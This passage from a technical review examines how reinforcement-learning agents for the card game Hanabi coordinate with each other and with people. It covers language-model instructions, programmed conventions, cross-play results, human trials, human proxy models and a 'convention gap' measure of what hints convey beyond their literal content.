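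One of their two instructions tells the agent to play the cards that a colour hint points to, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint of its own. The other swaps colour and number. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the instruction and a short description of the partner's last move, then answers whether the agent should make each kind of move. The "yes" and "no" answers become a set of probabilities, *p*, that favours the moves with a "yes". During training, the agent chooses the move with the highest

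Q(*h*, *a*) + λ log *p*(*a* | *h*),

where Q is the agent's own estimate of the move's value and λ sets how much the instruction counts. The researchers reduced λ as training went on.

GPT-3.5 generates all its answers here before training begins and never plays Hanabi itself. Its input omits the rules and most of the table. The whole project cost about $200 in fees. The descriptions of possible hints don't distinguish one colour from another, so they can't encourage a code that gives "blue" a special meaning.

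In a simpler game, Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point and which lose one, while Bob is blindfolded. She says a number, and he picks a ball or quits. Agents trained without an instruction scored perfectly, but their responses to the numbers were arbitrary. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten runs reached the same natural policy. Bob takes the ball that Alice names, and when no good balls are left, she repeats her last number and he quits. The agents learned this signal for quitting from the reward, since the instruction doesn't mention it.

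In Hanabi, both instructions changed how the agents played. Those told to use colour relied much more on colour hints and more often played cards whose colour was all they knew, and number hints had the matching effect. These are the scores from three runs of each version:

| Version | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| Colour instruction | 23.78 | 23.77 |
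| Number instruction | 23.92 | 23.78 |

Agents trained without instructions had equally high cross-play scores, so the instructions weren't the cause. All the agents began as OBL level 1 agents, which probably explains why separate runs agreed. An instruction selects among good ways of playing and gives a partner a description to read. But it has to be given during training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's advice to a finished agent, its self-play score fell and it played little better with the instructed agents.

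### Human conventions as ready-made moves

A designer can go further and program the conventions themselves, leaving the agent to learn when to use them. Each convention specifies a condition and a move for starting it, and a condition and a move for completing it. For example, if Bob has two red cards and the newest is playable, Alice can choose "start the newest-card convention", which the software turns into the hint "red". Bob sees only the hint, recognises that it fits the convention, and can either complete it by playing his newest card or do something else.

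Rainbow agents with a set of the H-Group's basic conventions as extra moves learned much faster than ordinary ones and scored higher in games with three or more players:

| Players | Ordinary Rainbow, self-play | With conventions, self-play | With conventions, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 | 20.65 | 17.02 |
| 3 | 18.71 | 20.32 | 18.60 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 20.09 | 18.56 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 19.05 | 17.69 |

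Two-player games gained the least, perhaps because two of the conventions, including the finesse, need a third player. The agents used conventions for about 70% of their moves but struggled to learn the discard convention, whose benefits come many turns later.

The cross-play figures overstate typical performance because they come from the best-performing combinations among ten trained agents. The improvement over ordinary Rainbow is also uncertain. In one comparison, ordinary agents scored only 2.91 points in two-player cross-play, but Canaan and colleagues' five Rainbow agents averaged 18.8 with one another, more than the agents with conventions.

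A shared list of conventions also works only if partners interpret them the same way. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers one of two agents towards a named human convention, either warning about 5s or "the chop", which makes discards predictable. It describes the chop as the newest card that no hint has marked. In the H-Group's system, the chop is the oldest such card, so two agents using these different definitions could discard from opposite ends of their hands.

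### Does it matter who writes the code?

Zero-shot coordination is meant for designers who work independently, but most studies have trained one team's code with several random seeds. Another team could follow the same description and make dozens of different small choices. In August 2026 Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters, in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*

Researchers used Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for this kind of research. They made 22 versions of the training program by varying details such as the network type, the number of layers, the starting weights and how the learning rate changed over time. Each version produced eight agents, 176 in all. They then dropped 11 versions whose agents averaged below 5 points in self-play, so that they wouldn't mistake incompetent play for a clash of conventions.

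Among the remaining 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Varying the code therefore made no measurable difference beyond that of varying the seed.

This weakens the objection that Other-Play's cross-play scores are high only because every agent came from the same program. It doesn't overturn the scores reported for Hanabi and, if anything, makes the usual test more credible. It also gives some reason to doubt that network design explains much of the difference between SAD's cross-play averages of 20.99 and 2.52, but only indirectly, because those agents trained without Other-Play. The paper cites earlier work in which two training settings did affect cross-play between such agents.

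The result also does not fully agree with the 2020 Hanabi experiments, in which Other-Play agents with more complicated networks coordinated less well with one another. The two studies used different games and learning algorithms, and the Yokai study excluded half of its versions. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds for OBL. Their versions were also variations on shared code, a milder test than having separate teams write a program from a published description.

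### Richer signals and compatible partners

Cross-play pairs agents that learned by the same method. Pairing an agent with a partner that plays in a different style is a harder test, and the OBL researchers made two such partners. Rank Bot, one of the Other-Play agents, uses number hints to ask for plays. Color Bot learned to use colour hints because it received an extra reward for them early in training.

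| Agent | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| OBL level 3 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| OBL level 4 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| K-level, trained with all levels | 17.01 | 17.62 |
| Other-Play | 22.81 | 4.05 |

Reading almost nothing into hints is a poor strategy for working with many different partners. Level 1, which does this, is the least arbitrary agent in the table, yet level 2 scores about five points higher with both partners. Presumably both bots usually hint at cards that will soon be useful, and level 2 scores higher because it assumes this.

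After that, each further level improves OBL's score with Color Bot but lowers it with Rank Bot. The higher levels rely on richer signals. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Fukushima and colleagues that OBL agents' plays succeed more often than the hints' literal content would predict, and that the gap widens with each level. The extra inferences help if the partner shares them but otherwise mislead the agent. Other-Play is the extreme case, as its agents understand each other almost perfectly but barely understand Color Bot. The K-level agent that trained with many partners has the most even results but never scores above 18 points.

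Richer signalling therefore makes an agent's compatibility depend more on its partner, but doesn't always reduce it. The cross-play score may not show this. OBL's cross-play score rises at every level, even when its score with Rank Bot falls.

None of these partners is a person. The Other-Play paper uses cross-play as an easy first check, on the grounds that agents that can't understand others trained by the same method are unlikely to understand people. A low score therefore suggests that an agent would also do badly with people, but a high score is not evidence that people could play with it. If every training run produced agents that took any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", their cross-play scores would be excellent, but a human partner wouldn't know what the hints meant.

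## Trials of trained agents with people and with models of people

A few researchers have tested trained agents with people. Because these trials are slow and expensive, others have built programs that imitate people and had the agents play thousands of games with them.

### Other-Play at a board game club

Hu and colleagues tested their Other-Play agent with 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with the self-play SAD agent that Hu and Foerster had released. The order was random, and the participants had no information about either agent. Some shuffles are much harder than others, so two people played each shuffle, one with each agent.

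| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (partial scoring) | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games lost on a third failed play | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffles, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = 0.004). Colour shuffling probably explains much of its lead, but the two agents' training set-ups also differed somewhat, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of colour shuffling.

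The two kinds of agent differed by 6.6 points when playing with people, a gap that would have been hard to predict from their cross-play scores. Those differed by only about one point (20.99 and 22.07), though with slightly different kinds of partners.

Partial scoring also makes both results look better than strict scoring would. Only 55% of the Other-Play games and 15% of the self-play games avoided a third failed play. Even if all of those games had earned perfect scores, the averages under strict scoring would have been 13.75 and 3.75.

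### Similar scores, different opinions

Hu and colleagues measured only the score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) also asked people what they thought of their AI partners. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* compares an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, then the rule-based agent with the highest self-play score.

After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent. The trial was single-blind, so participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. They rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

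Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but in the final comparison participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about partner quality. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, found it more reliable, and thought it was the better player and had a better grasp of the game. They also said that they understood it better and that it understood them better. They were split only on which agent took more mental effort, and their comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes took less effort because they had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," after the agent failed to act on several hints.

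The 19 participants who considered themselves most experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, said of the reaction to Other-Play, "In short, they hated it" (TechTalks, *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds*, 2021).

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

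Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. This fits the complaint about wasted hints. An experienced player who hints at a playable card expects her partner to understand why, and if he discards instead, she concludes that he didn't. A novice has fewer such expectations for the agent to violate.

The trial is stronger evidence about opinions than about scores. One participant's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points, and with so much variation a trial of 29 people could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The trial also tested only one rule-based agent and one learned agent. SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, so people may have preferred it because its conventions were familiar rather than because it was rule-based.

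### Learned agents that people rated well

A larger trial supports that explanation. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people each play with two agents chosen at random from a set of eight. Participants played four games with each agent, the first for practice, and then answered six questions about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding.

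Agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL) received some of the highest ratings in the 2025 trial, so people don't reject an agent just because it learned to play. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings to each other. The paper presents this as agreeing with the 2021 trial, but participants in that trial clearly favoured SmartBot. The most likely reason for the difference is that most of the 2021 participants were experienced players, while most of the 2025 participants came from a university laboratory's general pool of volunteers. Novices in the 2021 trial also rated the two agents similarly.

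The team's score again correlated only weakly with how people rated an agent (0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that moved at random). A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with differently trained agents had no significant correlation with ratings (0.05). Other measures taken from games between agents did slightly better, including how varied an agent's moves were (0.30). But without the random agent there were only seven agents to compare, so small differences between these correlations don't mean much.

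Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent's play, the information available to the agent already showed that the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, that information showed that the discarded card was playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that making such discards on one more turn in a hundred lowers an agent's rating by nine points on a 35-point scale. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one did so on more than about 0.5% of its turns.

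Researchers at the Honda Research Institute and the University of Lübeck have developed questionnaires to measure how cooperative a partner seems. A pilot study, *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt et al., 2024), found signs that people saw rule-based and learned agents differently. In the full study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026), 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, the rule-based agent Piers, and a Rainbow agent trained by playing with Piers. The students then rated statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve" from 1 to 6.

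| Partner | Perceived cooperativity (1 to 6) | Sense of being a team (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 73 |
| Piers (rule-based) | 3.7 | 68 |
| Rainbow (learned) | 2.4 | 35 |

The students rated the program with handwritten rules based on human play as almost as cooperative as a person. They played first, then learned whether their partner was human, and then gave their ratings. Knowing this could explain some of the person's slightly higher rating, but not the much larger gap between the two programs.

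Rainbow is a poor representative of learned agents, though. Canaan and colleagues' Rainbow agent, which had also trained with a single rule-based partner, averaged 0.4 points with a copy of itself. The low rating is therefore better evidence about this way of training than about learning in general.

### Agents that learned from human games

None of the learned agents described so far was trained on games played by people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. Researchers usually use such data to train one network to imitate the players, then use reinforcement learning to train a second, called a best response, to score as highly as possible with the first. But the best response can learn to exploit the imitator's mistakes, which real people may not make.

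Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called piKL3, which has three steps:

1. Use search to create stronger imitators of several skill levels, while keeping their moves close to human ones.
2. Train a best response to these imitators that also favours moves people would make. It uses the formula that Hu and Sadigh later adapted for written instructions, but takes the probabilities from the original imitator instead of a language model.
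3. Search again during play, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar situations.

In the first trial, 56 people of mixed ability each played with a human expert, an ordinary best response and piKL3, without knowing which was which. The programs paused before they moved, so that their speed wouldn't give them away. These are the average scores under strict scoring:

| Participants | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
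|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

(The other two participants had only just learned the rules.)

Hu and colleagues conclude that both programs outperformed the human experts. The averages for all participants have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a lead of two or three points is at most weak evidence that the programs play better. Two experts who had never met averaged 23 points, while an expert and a beginner averaged 9, a much larger difference. Much of the experts' strength apparently comes from conventions they share with other experts, which don't help when a partner doesn't know them.

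In a second trial, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the ordinary best response, with perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Both averages were well above experts' averages with the same programs in the first trial, perhaps because these experts had time to get used to the programs.

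### Building a human proxy

Hu and colleagues lacked the budget and the volunteers to test which of piKL3's three steps mattered. A human proxy, which is an agent trained on records of human play, avoids this problem because it can stand in for a person in any number of test games. Earlier researchers didn't release the proxies they built, so others could not repeat their tests.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a shared set of four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They keep the proxies on a server so that nobody can train an agent against them. Anyone who wants to test an agent must first register the experiment, and the agent then gets 1,000 games.

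The data came from hanab.live, a site whose players use the H-Group's conventions to varying degrees. The researchers had 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. They first trained a network to predict each player's next move from everything that player had seen during the game. This produced an imitation policy, π_BC (BC stands for "behavioural cloning", the technical term for this kind of imitation). They then let a copy of it improve through reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Training the copy, π_HP, minimises

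(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(π_BC ‖ π_HP).

L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which training reduces by making moves that lead to higher scores more likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π_HP is from π_BC. It is the sum of π_BC(*a*) × log(π_BC(*a*) / π_HP(*a*)) over all possible moves *a*, and it is 0 when the policies are identical. The weight λ was 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other.

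Suppose that in some position the imitation policy plays a card 60% of the time, hints 30% of the time and discards 10% of the time. If the proxy shifts to 80%, 15% and 5%, D is only 0.10. If it instead discards 80% of the time and plays or hints 10% of the time each, D is 1.20. The proxy can therefore put more probability on moves that people already favour, but it needs a large gain in score to offset the penalty for abandoning them.

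The second stage, reinforcement learning, is necessary because imitation fails in unfamiliar positions. In self-play, the two-player imitators scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player imitators in 76% and 66%. After reinforcement learning, each of the four proxies scored zero in at most 0.4% of games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

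- **Predicting human moves.** In games kept out of training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time, compared with 67% for pure imitation. The human's move was among their four likeliest choices 95% of the time.
- **Playing with the imitators.** Proxies cooperated well with the pure imitation policies in most games, though some games still failed completely.
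- **Comparing habits.** In the human two-player games, players knew on average 44% of the colours and numbers of the cards they played, and they gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could. The proxies' figures were within two percentage points of these.
- **Removing the penalty.** With λ set to 0, the agents became much worse partners for both the proxies and the imitators.

These checks make it unlikely that the proxies drifted into a private code. They are weaker evidence that the proxies understand hints as people do. The averages could match even if a proxy played its cards for different reasons than people do, and recorded games show that clones of human play lose some of what people convey. The checks also used records and programs from a single community and involved no live players.

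### What agents scored with the proxies

The challenge released 1,858 two-player games for anyone to train on. Apart from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, these are the two-player results published with the paper in 2025:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator | Public set | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
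| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the penalty | Public set | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation only | Public set | 2.12 | 0 |

For comparison, the proxies averaged 22.76 points when playing with copies of themselves. A best response to an imitator trained on the full private collection averaged 22.59 when playing with the proxies.

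OBL scored highest without any human data. But the best response gained about three points, enough to overtake OBL, when its imitator learned from the full collection of human games. The results suggest that human games are useful, though existing methods make poor use of a small number of them.

Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with a varied pool of partners, here 36 self-play agents, each saved at four stages of training. It did no better on average than Other-Play. This result is consistent with Hu and Sadigh's doubt that such pools include humanlike partners, but it comes from a single training run because the researchers only had the resources for one.

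The means and medians differ so much because the challenge uses strict scoring, which gives a team 0 for any game it loses on a third failed play. Suppose a team averages 20 points in the games it completes but loses 30% of its games this way. Its mean is 0.7 × 20 = 14, but its median, the score of the middle game, stays close to 20 because it doesn't depend on how low the worst scores are. Other-Play's results look much like this. It usually cooperates well with the proxies but scores 0 in some games. OBL's mean and median are only a point apart, so it can't have failed this way often. Pure imitation's median of 0 means it lost at least half of its games.

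The challenge also has an optional test in which agents predict the moves of human players. Of these seven agents, pure imitation of the public games had the lowest error (0.86) but was by far the worst partner. The best response ranked second as a partner despite having the second-highest error (10.82). An agent can evidently play well with humanlike partners without playing like them, as long as it responds well to what they do.

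The order changed in three-player games, for which Dizdarević and colleagues had no OBL agent to test. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning did best among these methods, with a mean of 14.03, while the best response fell to 11.89.

### How well do proxies stand in for people?

OBL's 21.04 is about five points above an earlier estimate. In 2022, Hu and colleagues wrote that agents trained without human data, including OBL, scored around 16 with an imitator of Board Game Arena players. Their own agents, which had learned from human games, scored around 23 with their own imitator.

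A likely explanation is that the two kinds of proxy represent different people. The Board Game Arena games averaged 15.88 points and the hanab.live games 23.09, though part of this gap may come from how the collections treat lost games. The lowest score in the hanab.live collection is 1, so games that would score 0 under strict scoring must be either missing or partially scored. The newer proxies were also trained with reinforcement learning to remove many of their mistakes. OBL's result is therefore best read as an estimate of how it would do with strong players who have studied the H-Group's conventions. A casual player would probably score lower with it.

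Proxies also don't react to a bad partner as people do. Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on human games probably miss how a loss of trust changes a person's effort and strategy. The participant who saw no point in giving Other-Play more hints is an example. People also learn from one game to the next, and scores in the 2021 trial rose between the first set of games and the second. The proxies take account of what has happened in the current game but have no memory of earlier ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2024), a study of the word game Codenames, gives people's reliance on social dynamics as one reason such games have been hard for AI, and a record of moves captures only part of those dynamics.

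Even so, trials with people and tests with proxies agree on some comparisons. Other-Play beat self-play in both, although the trials and tests used different agents. OBL did best with the proxies and was among the agents that the 241 participants rated highest. This agreement is more convincing because the participants came mostly from a general pool, while the proxies learned from H-Group players.

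A proxy can only produce a score, and people's preferences often don't match their scores. Scores alone would have given a designer no reason to choose SmartBot over Other-Play in 2021, and would not have shown how strongly experienced players felt about the two agents. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that the proxies still need testing with people, and propose having participants play with both the proxies and other people, then comparing their experiences as well as their scores.

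## Recorded games: measuring what hints convey beyond their literal content

A team's score doesn't show how much its players read into each other's hints. Level 1 agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL) take hints almost literally, yet they score about as well as Rainbow agents, which use conventions. In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues proposed a measure called the convention gap, which can distinguish such teams. It compares how often played cards failed with how often they would have failed if hints had conveyed only their literal content.

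### How the gap works

For every play in a set of recorded games, software calculates the literal failure probability, which was 7/9 in the red-card example. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that really failed:

Convention gap = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N − (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

N is the number of plays, pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if that play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If Bob makes 100 plays that each have a literal failure probability of 60%, and 10 of them fail, his gap is +50 percentage points.

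The paper works through one such probability. Suppose hints have narrowed one of Bob's cards to a red or blue 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. Bob can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 across Alice's hand and the discard pile.

| What the card could be | Copies Bob can't see | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4 or red 5 | 1 of each | No |
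| Blue 2 or blue 5 | 1 of each | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |

Three of the eight remaining copies would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8.

This simple count works only because Bob knows nothing about his other cards. If he already knew from hints that another card in his hand was the red 2, this card couldn't be the red 2, and the probability would rise to 5/7. The software therefore considers every hand that the hints allow and weights each one by the number of ways it could have been dealt from the deck. The result is exact and doesn't require a trained model.

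### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content.
- The player uses only the record of the game, meaning the moves so far and the cards in view.

The second condition is demanding, but Alice meets it if she picks one of Bob's cards at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its number. All the hands that fit her hint were equally likely to produce it, so the hint only rules out the hands it contradicts. Likewise, every shuffle that fits the whole record of the game was equally likely to produce it, so counting those shuffles gives the true chance that a card will fail. Whether Bob plays boldly or timidly doesn't change the gap, because whatever he plays will fail as often as the count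 predicts.

The researchers checked this by simulating partners of this kind with six different players, some very cautious and some reckless. Over 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

If the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record, a lasting gap must come from the partner's choices, though not necessarily from a convention in any rich sense. In another simulation, one program always played the newest card indicated by the latest hint. Its partner was IGGI, the handwritten agent that prefers to hint at playable cards. Neither program models the other, yet the first program's gap was +15.5. With the coin-tossing partner, its gap was about zero.

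### People and rule-based agents

Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap in three collections of two-player games. The first contains 425 games that people played with each other on hanab.live over nine days in February 2026; the researchers had removed nearly all suspected bots. The second is the public record of people's games with Eger and colleagues' three agents. For the third, the researchers simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based agents.

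| Whose plays | Number of plays | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People playing with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People playing with AI agents | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents' gap is close to zero mainly because they take few risks. For 82% of their plays, the literal content of hints and the visible cards guaranteed that the card would fit, and four of the seven agents made only such plays. These plays add nothing to the gap, whatever the partner's hints implied. The gap of −0.6 is therefore weak evidence that their partners' hints conveyed nothing beyond their literal content, and several of these agents choose hints that point to playable cards.

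Leaving out the guaranteed plays gives a fairer comparison. The gap is then +45.2 for people with people, +25.2 for people with AI agents and −3.5 for the rule-based agents. Besides having different partners, the people came from different websites and probably had different skill levels.

In a later analysis of the same hanab.live games, the gap was still +22.1 for pairs who appeared together only once and whose members each appeared in at most two games. These players had little chance to develop conventions together, so they had probably learned the H-Group's beforehand. The +26.2 figure therefore describes people who have studied how to play.

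People in human pairs also did well with cards that no hint had pointed to, though these made up only 5% of plays. By the literal count, 68.5% of these plays should have failed, but only 22.3% did. When people played with AI partners, such plays failed more often than expected from the literal count, at 84.3% instead of 72.2%. A likely reason is that these partners hint at playable cards first, so the absence of a hint makes a card less likely to be playable than the literal count suggests.

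### Eger and colleagues' games again

The games with Outer, Intentional and Full help show whether hints or discards made the difference in the 2017 trial. The new analysis separates people's plays by partner.

| Partner | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

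People took about the same literal risk with all three partners, but the risky plays succeeded far less often with Outer. Outer's hints may explain this, since plays that people made directly after a hint failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with either of the others. Outer's hints eliminated slightly more possibilities across the whole hand (39%, compared with 36% to 37% for the others), but only 44% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. This makes it much more likely that hints, and not just better discards, caused the difference in 2017.

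The contrast with Outer isn't due to different people playing with different agents. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, and 20 of the 21 who did so with Intentional and Outer had a larger gap with Intentional. Comparing the same people doesn't rule out practice effects, though. The contrast also remains when the games with Eger and colleagues' five fixed deck orders are left out. Whether the gap is larger with Full or Intentional is uncertain. It is 3.9 percentage points larger with Full when every play counts equally, but the two are level when every participant counts equally.

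These games also show that a larger gap doesn't mean better play. People had the largest gap with Full, yet 61% of those games ended on a third failed play, compared with 26% of games with Intentional. Under strict scoring, games averaged 7.2 points with Full and 12.1 with Intentional. The extra failures came mostly from Full itself, which made about 920 failed plays, compared with 686 by its human partners and almost none by Intentional.

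Full still had fewer failures than the literal count predicts, with a gap of +16.9 on its own plays. If Full used only the record, the people's choices of hint conveyed more to it than colours and numbers. The other two agents can't provide similar evidence about people's hints because Intentional made only four plays with any literal risk and Outer only two, so their gaps had to be close to zero.

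### From level 1 to level 5

Fukushima and colleagues also ran the released OBL agents for 1,000 self-play games per level. The release included a fifth level, whose results the original OBL paper doesn't report.

| OBL level | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
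| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier if hints are read literally, yet their plays fail less often than those of level 1 agents. The small gap at level 1 arises because those agents choose hints that will be useful, so their choices reveal something about the cards. It isn't a flaw in the measure.

An overall gap near zero can also result from large differences that cancel out. When level 1 played with level 5, level 1's gap was only +0.1, which combined −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to, +2.5 on cards with one hint and +0.3 on cards with more.

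A month later, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) sorted the plays of OBL agents and of the same hanab.live players by what had happened to each card beforehand.

| Situation of the played card | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | People: share of plays | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner has just given a colour hint about it | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
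| Partner has just given a number hint about it | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| Hinted earlier | 33.7% | +6.4 | 41.1% | +16.8 |
| Never hinted, newest card | 0.8% | +23.5 | 2.9% | +48.8 |
| Never hinted, older card | 0.7% | +18.3 | 2.5% | +43.2 |

Immediate plays after a colour hint account for 75% of level 5's total gap. By the literal count, 41.1% of these cards should fail, but only 0.8% do. At level 1, the gap for the same situation is only +1.0. Most of the rise in the gap from level to level therefore seems to come from one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable, as the red-card example predicts.

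However, Level 5 responds to more than the latest hint. Its largest gap, +62.2, was on cards that it knew only by colour and had held for at least one more turn before playing. Either it remembered what the hint implied or it took the lack of a later warning as a good sign, but the gap doesn't show which.

### Signalling and listening

A record of successful plays doesn't prove that the players understood each other. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or will do, and positive listening means that the messages change how another agent behaves.

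They found that an agent's messages can predict its own actions without influencing the other agent. In their game, two agents exchange messages that don't directly affect their rewards, then act at the same time. The rewards come from a payoff table that changes randomly every round. After training, the agents' messages predicted their own actions, which looks like communication. But when the researchers tried different messages in the version with two actions per player, 89% of test games showed almost no effect on the other agent's choice. They also trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before delivery, and the original messages predicted the senders' actions just as well.

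The action and the message were related by accident because the same network layers chose both. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks, the relationship almost disappeared.

If the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record, a lasting convention gap is evidence of positive signalling, meaning that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in ways that the literal content doesn't capture. It isn't evidence of listening. Listening is also a weak requirement in Hanabi, because even an agent that takes every hint literally changes its behaviour when it learns a colour. It is harder to establish whether a player responds to what the partner's *choice* of hint implied. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, even counts a receiver as listening if it processes a message and then disregards it, which would be hard to detect in a record of moves.

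There is some evidence about how people use the hints they receive. For each turn when a person played a card, Fukushima and colleagues identified the card in the same hand with the lowest literal failure probability. In games between people, those safest-looking cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time. People did better by playing cards that looked riskier, so they were evidently using something beyond the literal probabilities. When their partner was Outer, people's choices did no better than the safest-looking cards, within the margin of error. The timing of hints also helped predict which card a person would play, even after accounting for the card's literal risk.

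This is consistent with people responding to what a hint implies, but doesn't prove that they do. A player might instead follow a fixed habit that the partner has learned to accommodate. The hanab.live records also can't rule out that players used information from outside the game, such as chat or a partner's hesitation. Fukushima and colleagues suggest changing a player's partner to separate these possibilities.

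Fukushima and Puphal did something close to this by pairing agents from different OBL levels. With a copy of itself, level 5 fails on about 1% of the cards it plays right after a colour hint, compared with 13.3% when the hint comes from level 1. It continued to treat colour hints as requests to play, although level 1 gives them partly for their literal information. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level 1 agents score together. Level 5 responds to more than the literal content of a hint, but its response is fixed by training, so it doesn't learn what a particular partner means.

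### Blocking conventions

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much conventions are worth to the team by preventing level 5 from using some of them. Knowing which plays beat the literal count doesn't show this. They divided level 5's plays into much finer categories than the five in the table and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Whenever the network's preferred move was a play from a blocked category, the software made the network's next choice instead.

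Blocking any common kind of play lowers the score somewhat, so they also ran games in which they blocked plays at random, equally often. The largest category made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of +57. Blocking it lowered the average score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking at the same rate. The difference of 0.12 was too small to distinguish from zero. Blocking each of the other seven categories also had no clear effect beyond that of random blocking.

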